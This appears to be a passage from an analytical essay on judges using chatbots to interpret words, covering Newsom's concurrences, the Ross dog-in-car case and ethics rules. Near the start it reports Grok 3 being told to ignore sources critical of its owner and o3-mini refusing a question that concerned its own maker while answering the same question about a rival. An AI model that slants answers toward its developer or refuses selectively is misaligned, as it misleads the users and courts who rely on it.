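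Curl and colleagues think the problem goes much deeper, because a judge who asks a chatbot what a word means hands part of the job to a private company with its own interests, and outsiders cannot independently check what the company has built into the model. Users discovered that Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Curl and colleagues also asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, for examples of legislation that could inspire a law aimed at large technology companies like OpenAI. It refused, but when they asked about OpenAI's competitor Anthropic instead, it suggested a European law. They argue that a developer could just as easily train a model to read contracts and statutes in its owner's favour.

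None of their examples involves a false definition of an ordinary word. They show that a company can tilt its chatbot's answers and that some chatbots have given answers that suited their makers, but they don't prove that anyone has rigged a legal interpretation. Still, the Grok case casts some doubt on Newsom's reply about business interest. xAI's head of engineering said that an employee had "pushed the change without asking", so a company's long-term interest may not restrain everyone who works there. A company also has more to gain from tilting a definition if it faces many lawsuits over the same word. But users found the instruction and xAI said it had removed it, so companies have some reason to fear exposure. They have less reason to fear it when a change is subtle, because outsiders might never notice.

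Defenders of chatbots sometimes compare them to law clerks, who research and draft for judges without anyone objecting that the judge has given up the job. Curl and colleagues answer that judges vet and employ their clerks, and would be unhappy to find them taking instructions from OpenAI. Dictionary publishers are private companies too, but they argue that judges will defer more to a chatbot because they can ask it whether a word fits the facts of the case. Newsom's advice to ask only for a general meaning partly addresses this concern, but it doesn't stop the company from changing the model during a lawsuit. A downloaded copy, which Waldon and colleagues recommend, would stay the same but would keep any slant the developer had already given it.

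Asking several models is Newsom's best protection against a single dishonest company. If one model gave an odd answer that helped its maker, comparing it with the others' answers would probably expose it, and a judge could leave out any model made by a party to the case. But asking several models protects less against text planted on the public web, because several companies may collect the same pages, and it doesn't help with a slant that the models share.

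Patel and colleagues found signs of such a slant in models from six companies. People's median answer was that a carmaker should reasonably spend 15% of its profits on additional safety features, while the models' median answer was 5%. People's answers allowed an employer to bar a former worker from joining competitors for 6 months, while the models' answers allowed 12 months. The researchers call these results suggestive. The study does not establish what caused them, and they could have arisen without any company intending them. On safety spending, the models' answers clustered tightly around the low figure, so a judge who compared several models would have found similar answers.

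## One tool among several, and the fear of robot judges

Newsom's fourth risk, a slide towards "robo judges", concerns judges more than chatbots. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Snell* decision, he gave two reasons for doubting that it would happen. He cited Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote in his 2023 report on the federal courts that law will always have grey areas that call for human judgment. He also emphatically rejected the idea that a judge should ask a chatbot what a word means, apply the answer mechanically to the facts and rule.

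The appeal to Roberts is less reassuring than it sounds, because judges may not always exercise the human judgment that the law needs. The meaning of "landscaping" was itself a grey area, and Newsom turned to ChatGPT when he was stuck on it. A judge who is stuck has the most judgment to exercise and may be most tempted to leave it to a model.

His denial is accurate about his own proposal, but people who fear robot judges worry about what others will do once the practice becomes familiar. On 8 June 2024, eleven days after the court published *Snell*, the lawyer Adam Unikowsky began a series of blog posts in which he gave Claude whole case files and asked it to write the judicial opinions, according to Grimmelmann and colleagues. Unikowsky is an appellate lawyer, not a judge, so his posts are no evidence that courts are changing, but they show how easily someone can go from consulting a model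 to having it write the opinion.

Newsom's preference for asking general questions helps keep the decision with the judge. ChatGPT's definition of landscaping leaves open whether installing a trampoline counts, so a judge who reads it still has to work out the answer and explain it. A judge who asks the model directly whether it counts, as Newsom also did in *Snell*, can skip that work.

### Flaws in every tool

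Newsom starts his case for using LLMs alongside other tools with the weaknesses of those tools. Judges tend to treat dictionaries "as if delivered by a prophet", he wrote, but people make them. Merriam-Webster's editors spend a couple of hours a day reading published material and marking new words and uses, which go into a database of more than 70 million words. A definer then decides whether to add or change an entry. Scalia and Garner, whose treatise supplied Newsom's rule of ordinary meaning, warned that two editors might have compiled a dictionary quickly and cheaply, and that readers who skip the preface may not understand why the senses appear in a particular order.

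Some researchers have surveyed ordinary people to show that dictionaries don't always capture how the public understands legal texts. Newsom found the surveys interesting but "wildly impractical", because judges and lawyers have neither the time nor the money to poll the public. That is true of a dispute over one trampoline but less so of large cases, and parties in trademark disputes often pay for consumer surveys.

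Newsom objected to corpus linguistics because the people who compile a collection of texts have too much discretion over what goes in. He thought LLMs didn't necessarily carry the same risk. This is his least convincing comparison, because AI developers also choose and filter their text, usually in private. Both sides in a case can also read the sentences behind a corpus count, but not those behind a chatbot's definition.

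In his second concurrence, in the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Deleon* (2024), Newsom wrote that the ideal way to gauge a phrase's meaning would be to survey every living speaker of American English. He objects to surveys because of their cost, and LLMs appeal to him as a cheap approximation. He disclaimed any "scientific certainty" and gave LLMs an "auxiliary role" in helping judges "triangulate" ordinary meaning.

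### Whether the tools are independent

Judges can triangulate a word's ordinary meaning by comparing several sources, but this works only if the sources make different mistakes. Suppose a word has two possible senses, equally likely at the outset to be the ordinary one, and three sources each pick the right sense 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and all three agree, the chance that they are right is about 98%. If the third source copies the second, the chance falls to about 94%, the same as for two independent sources that agree. If the second and third both copy the first, it falls to 80%, although the judge's opinion will still appear to rest on three sources.

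A judge who looks up a common word and then asks ChatGPT may be consulting much the same source twice, as the phrase that both chatbots shared with Wikipedia suggests. The overlap matters less for phrases that dictionaries leave out. Newsom pointed out in *Deleon* that a model has to distinguish a teacher who passed out an assignment from one who passed out on the floor, and it can do so without a dictionary entry for either use. That makes "physically restrained" a better term to ask an LLM about than "landscaping" was.

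Even there, the answers may reflect specialised usage rather than everyday speech. Six of ChatGPT's ten answers in *Deleon* mention medicine or health care, where "physical restraint" is a professional term with its own rules. If the model learned the phrase largely from hospital policies and police manuals, its answer is independent of dictionaries but leans towards the usage that judges are supposed to set aside under the ordinary-meaning rule.

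### An answer the judge has already read

Newsom distrusted answers that matched his own first view, but he tested ChatGPT's definition poorly in *Snell*. He asked ChatGPT about the trampoline, and the answer repeated the definition almost word for word before applying it. He did better in *Deleon* by asking another company's chatbot.

These checks guard against welcoming an answer too readily, but they do less to stop an answer from influencing a judge who is unsure. Newsom's gut reaction to the photographs was that Snell's work was not landscaping, but the chatbots' answers led him to think it "just might be". They may have reminded him of good reasons for a broad definition, or simply pulled him towards yes. His opinion is unusually candid, but he may not have been able to tell which had happened.

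The law already assumes that judges can put aside what they have read. In a trial without a jury, the judge who excludes evidence has often seen it and must ignore it. Nobody can check whether the judge succeeds in a given case. A judge who wants to use a chatbot could at least write down a provisional view, with reasons, before asking. Newsom came close to this by consulting dictionaries first in *Snell* and by starting from Rosenbaum's dictionary analysis in *Deleon*.

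Mixon (2025), in *The invisible co-judge*, doubts that calling AI one tool among several solves the problem. Mixon is a managing attorney at a California appeal court and was writing in a personal capacity. He argues that lawyers would have to persuade both the judge they can see and a system whose workings nobody can examine, and that calling the system a tool might put only "a veneer of traditional reasoning" over a partly automated decision. The criticism applies best to a judge who consults a chatbot without disclosing it. Newsom disclosed his exchanges, but only in opinions issued with the court's decisions, after the lawyers had made their arguments. Inviting both sides to comment on the chatbots' answers beforehand would have addressed more of Mixon's objection.

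### When the tools disagree

Newsom never says how much weight an LLM's answer should have, and neither of his cases forced him to. In *Snell* the insurance application settled the outcome, and in *Deleon* the chatbots' answers matched the dictionaries, and earlier decisions bound the court anyway.

An additional data point makes a difference mainly in close cases, where it can break the tie. Suppose the meaning of "landscaping" had decided Snell's case, and the judge had only Merriam-Webster's definition, which requires a change to the plant cover, and ChatGPT's answer that installing the trampoline could count. The judge would have gained little from asking ChatGPT if he then followed the dictionary, but if he followed ChatGPT, its answer would have determined the outcome, however modestly the opinion described its role.

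Judges could treat disagreement between the tools as evidence that a word is ambiguous. The chatbot's answer then wouldn't decide the case directly, but it would still affect who wins. Courts commonly read ambiguous insurance policies in the policyholder's favour, as Branch was willing to assume for Snell, so every extra source that might disagree would give policyholders another chance to show ambiguity. Newsom doesn't discuss this. Judges face the same difficulty when two dictionaries conflict, and Scalia and Garner's advice to weigh them against each other doesn't provide a formula either. But judges can examine a dictionary's preface and examples to decide how far to trust it, and a chatbot offers little that is comparable.

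### Whether the answers measure meaning

An LLM is worth weighing alongside other tools only if it measures the right thing. In *Generative Misinterpretation* (Harvard Journal on Legislation, January 2026), Grimmelman and colleagues argue that LLMs face two gaps. The first is reliability, because small changes to a prompt or a system can reverse the result. The second is epistemic, because even a perfectly stable chatbot would be useless to a judge if its predictions didn't match how the relevant speakers understand the words. Similarly, a perfectly conducted survey of people who eat breakfast cereal would be a bad way to find the surface temperature of the sun.

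They also object that a chatbot can produce text that reads like the result of legal reasoning when no reasoning has taken place. They call this "Potemkin interpretation", after the fake villages of Russian legend. They argue that the public accepts judges' rulings because judges reason from legal sources to a conclusion.

The sun example is unfair to Newsom in one respect, because the way people use a word largely determines its ordinary meaning, whereas public opinion has no effect on the sun's temperature. A model trained on people's writing therefore at least starts with relevant material. GPT-4's results in the insurance study by Purushothama and colleagues also suggest that the second gap is partly closed, though not enough to justify relying on one answer.

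Newsom's best reply is that the alternatives were limited. Nobody was going to pay for a survey to settle what "landscaping" meant in Snell's policy, so the realistic choice was whether to add a chatbot to dictionaries and a judge's instinct. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman argue similarly that LLMs are "good enough" for many contract cases that now use more expensive methods. The objection about reasoning is also much stronger against Unikowsky, who asked an LLM for whole opinions, than against a judge who compares an LLM's definition with other evidence and explains the result. But Newsom's reply assumes that the judge really does make that comparison, and that a fluent answer of uncertain quality improves on instinct rather than merely making the judge more confident in it.

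*Extraordinary Meaning* (2025), a note in Georgetown's law and technology journal, calls widespread adoption of the models undesirable for now because of their practical problems, but predicts that more judges will follow Newsom and recommends best practices for those who do.

### Newsom's later remarks

In August 2024, Newsom told the legal writer David Lat on the podcast *The Great 'Concurrer'* that the response to *Snell* had been mostly positive and hadn't really changed his views. He mentioned that Unikowsky had found him too cautious, and said that some critics seemed to have read about the opinion but not the opinion itself. He repeated that nobody, "certainly not me", was suggesting that judges ask ChatGPT the question in the case and adopt its answer. He went a little further than before on dictionaries, saying that evidence of real-life usage from LLMs was no worse than "idealized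 dictionary meanings" and might be better.

In *Deleon*, three weeks later, Newsom adopted all his earlier caveats by reference and wrote that he believed in the usefulness of LLMs "perhaps more so with each interaction". He withdrew only one worry, a new one about answers that varied when he repeated a question. He still wanted judges to use LLMs alongside dictionaries and to make the decisions themselves.

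Newsom has continued to discuss the idea in public. In September 2025 he took part in *When Code Meets Canon* (2025), a Harvard Law School debate on whether judges should use LLMs. The Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group, also lists him on an AI panel at its 2025 convention and as the speaker at an Atlanta event on AI, corpus linguistics and the future of textualism.

### The dog in the hot car

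Other judges soon tried chatbots. The D.C. Court of Appeals' *Ross v United States* (2025) concerned Niya Ross, who left her dog, Cinnamon, in a parked car for an hour and twenty minutes on a 98-degree day (37°C), with the windows open a few inches. Firefighters freed the dog before Ross returned, and an animal control officer thought Cinnamon looked fine. The trial court convicted Ross of cruelty. The Court of Appeals reversed because the prosecution hadn't proved how hot the car was or that the dog had suffered.

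Judge Joshua Deahl dissented. He thought everyone knew that such a car was dangerous, and he tested this by asking ChatGPT, which answered that leaving a dog there was "very harmful". He then asked about an older case in which the court had thrown out a conviction for leaving a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25 degrees, and ChatGPT answered, in effect, that it depended. Deahl conceded that ChatGPT was "definitely not" a good proxy for common knowledge, since it could also supply obscure facts, such as that the forty-first element is niobium. But he argued that a belief is more likely to be common knowledge if it is true.

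The majority used ChatGPT to argue against Deahl. In an earlier case, the court had held that jurors could not simply assume that a working ten-year-old Dodge was worth more than $1,000. ChatGPT's estimate for such a car was $3,000 to $5,000, so a confident answer from it was a bad guide to what the court would accept as proof. Deahl responded by adding the legal standard to his question, as the National Law Review describes. ChatGPT's new response was that the danger to the dog was clear "beyond a reasonable doubt", but that whether the car's value met the same standard depended on other factors.

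This exchange gives some support to the fear of a slide. Nine months after *Snell*, Deahl, who cited it, asked a chatbot whether the facts met the criminal standard of proof, which was very close to the question before the court. But he had already explained his vote from the testimony, he called the ChatGPT passage "color commentary", and his side lost. The exchange also shows an advantage of disclosure, since the majority could try a question similar to the one Deahl had printed and show where the method failed.

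### Ethics rules and immunity

Judge John Howard joined the majority in *Ross* and wrote separately about judges' duties.

He thought both sides had used ChatGPT acceptably because they had used it to think harder about the case, with "no delegation of decision-making." He added that relying on a biased system could put a judge in conflict with the Model Code of Judicial Conduct, a template for judicial ethics rules. Its Rules 2.2 and 2.3 cover impartiality, fairness and bias. Rule 2.5 requires competence, so ignorance of the technology would be a weak excuse for misusing AI.

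Howard also raised a danger that Newsom doesn't mention in his concurrences. Howard's court names the judges on a case only a week before oral argument. A judge who uploaded the briefs before then to a chatbot that learns from its users' data could reveal who was on the panel. A judge who used such a chatbot to draft a decision could leak the court's deliberations. Neither problem arises from a general question about a word or a hot car. Browning (2025), in an article on appellate practice, adds that several provisions of the Model Code apply to the use of generative AI, whether or not a state's ethics body has addressed it.

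California's courts drafted a more specific policy in early 2025. Mixon reports that it called for checks on accuracy and bias, and for disclosure when AI output contributes substantially to a document for the public. Such a rule could miss the private influence that worries him, because a judge who asked a chatbot for a definition and then cited only a dictionary might reasonably think disclosure was unnecessary.

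Judges disagree about how much courts should use AI. Julien Neals, the New Jersey judge who withdrew a flawed opinion, blamed an intern's use of AI and banned his staff from using it for research and drafting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). Other judges told the outlet that courts had more to gain by embracing it. In *Judges On AI*, Albright, a federal trial judge in Texas, favours using AI to organise material so that judges have more time for contested issues. People would still make the decisions, though summaries can shape a decision by what they omit. In Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026), Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana said judges need to take extra care because an order they sign is "the law" even if it contains a mistake.

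In August 2026 a federal court considered *Phillips v. Parlade*, in which the plaintiff sued a state judge, alleging that she had relied entirely on AI to rule in his case. He argued that this was not a judicial act, so she had lost the immunity that protects judges from civil lawsuits. Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the claim, as the law professor Eugene Volokh reported in Reason. She held that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and that the plaintiff had cited no authority for treating the use of AI as a clear absence of jurisdiction.

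Navarro did not decide whether the allegation was true, and her ruling does not imply that she approved of the alleged conduct, since judicial immunity covers even malicious acts. Volokh notes that a litigant can still appeal or seek discipline in the state courts. An appeal can correct a bad ruling even if nobody knows how the judge reached it. But a complaint about delegation needs evidence of what happened in chambers, and a litigant who receives a well-written order will seldom have any.
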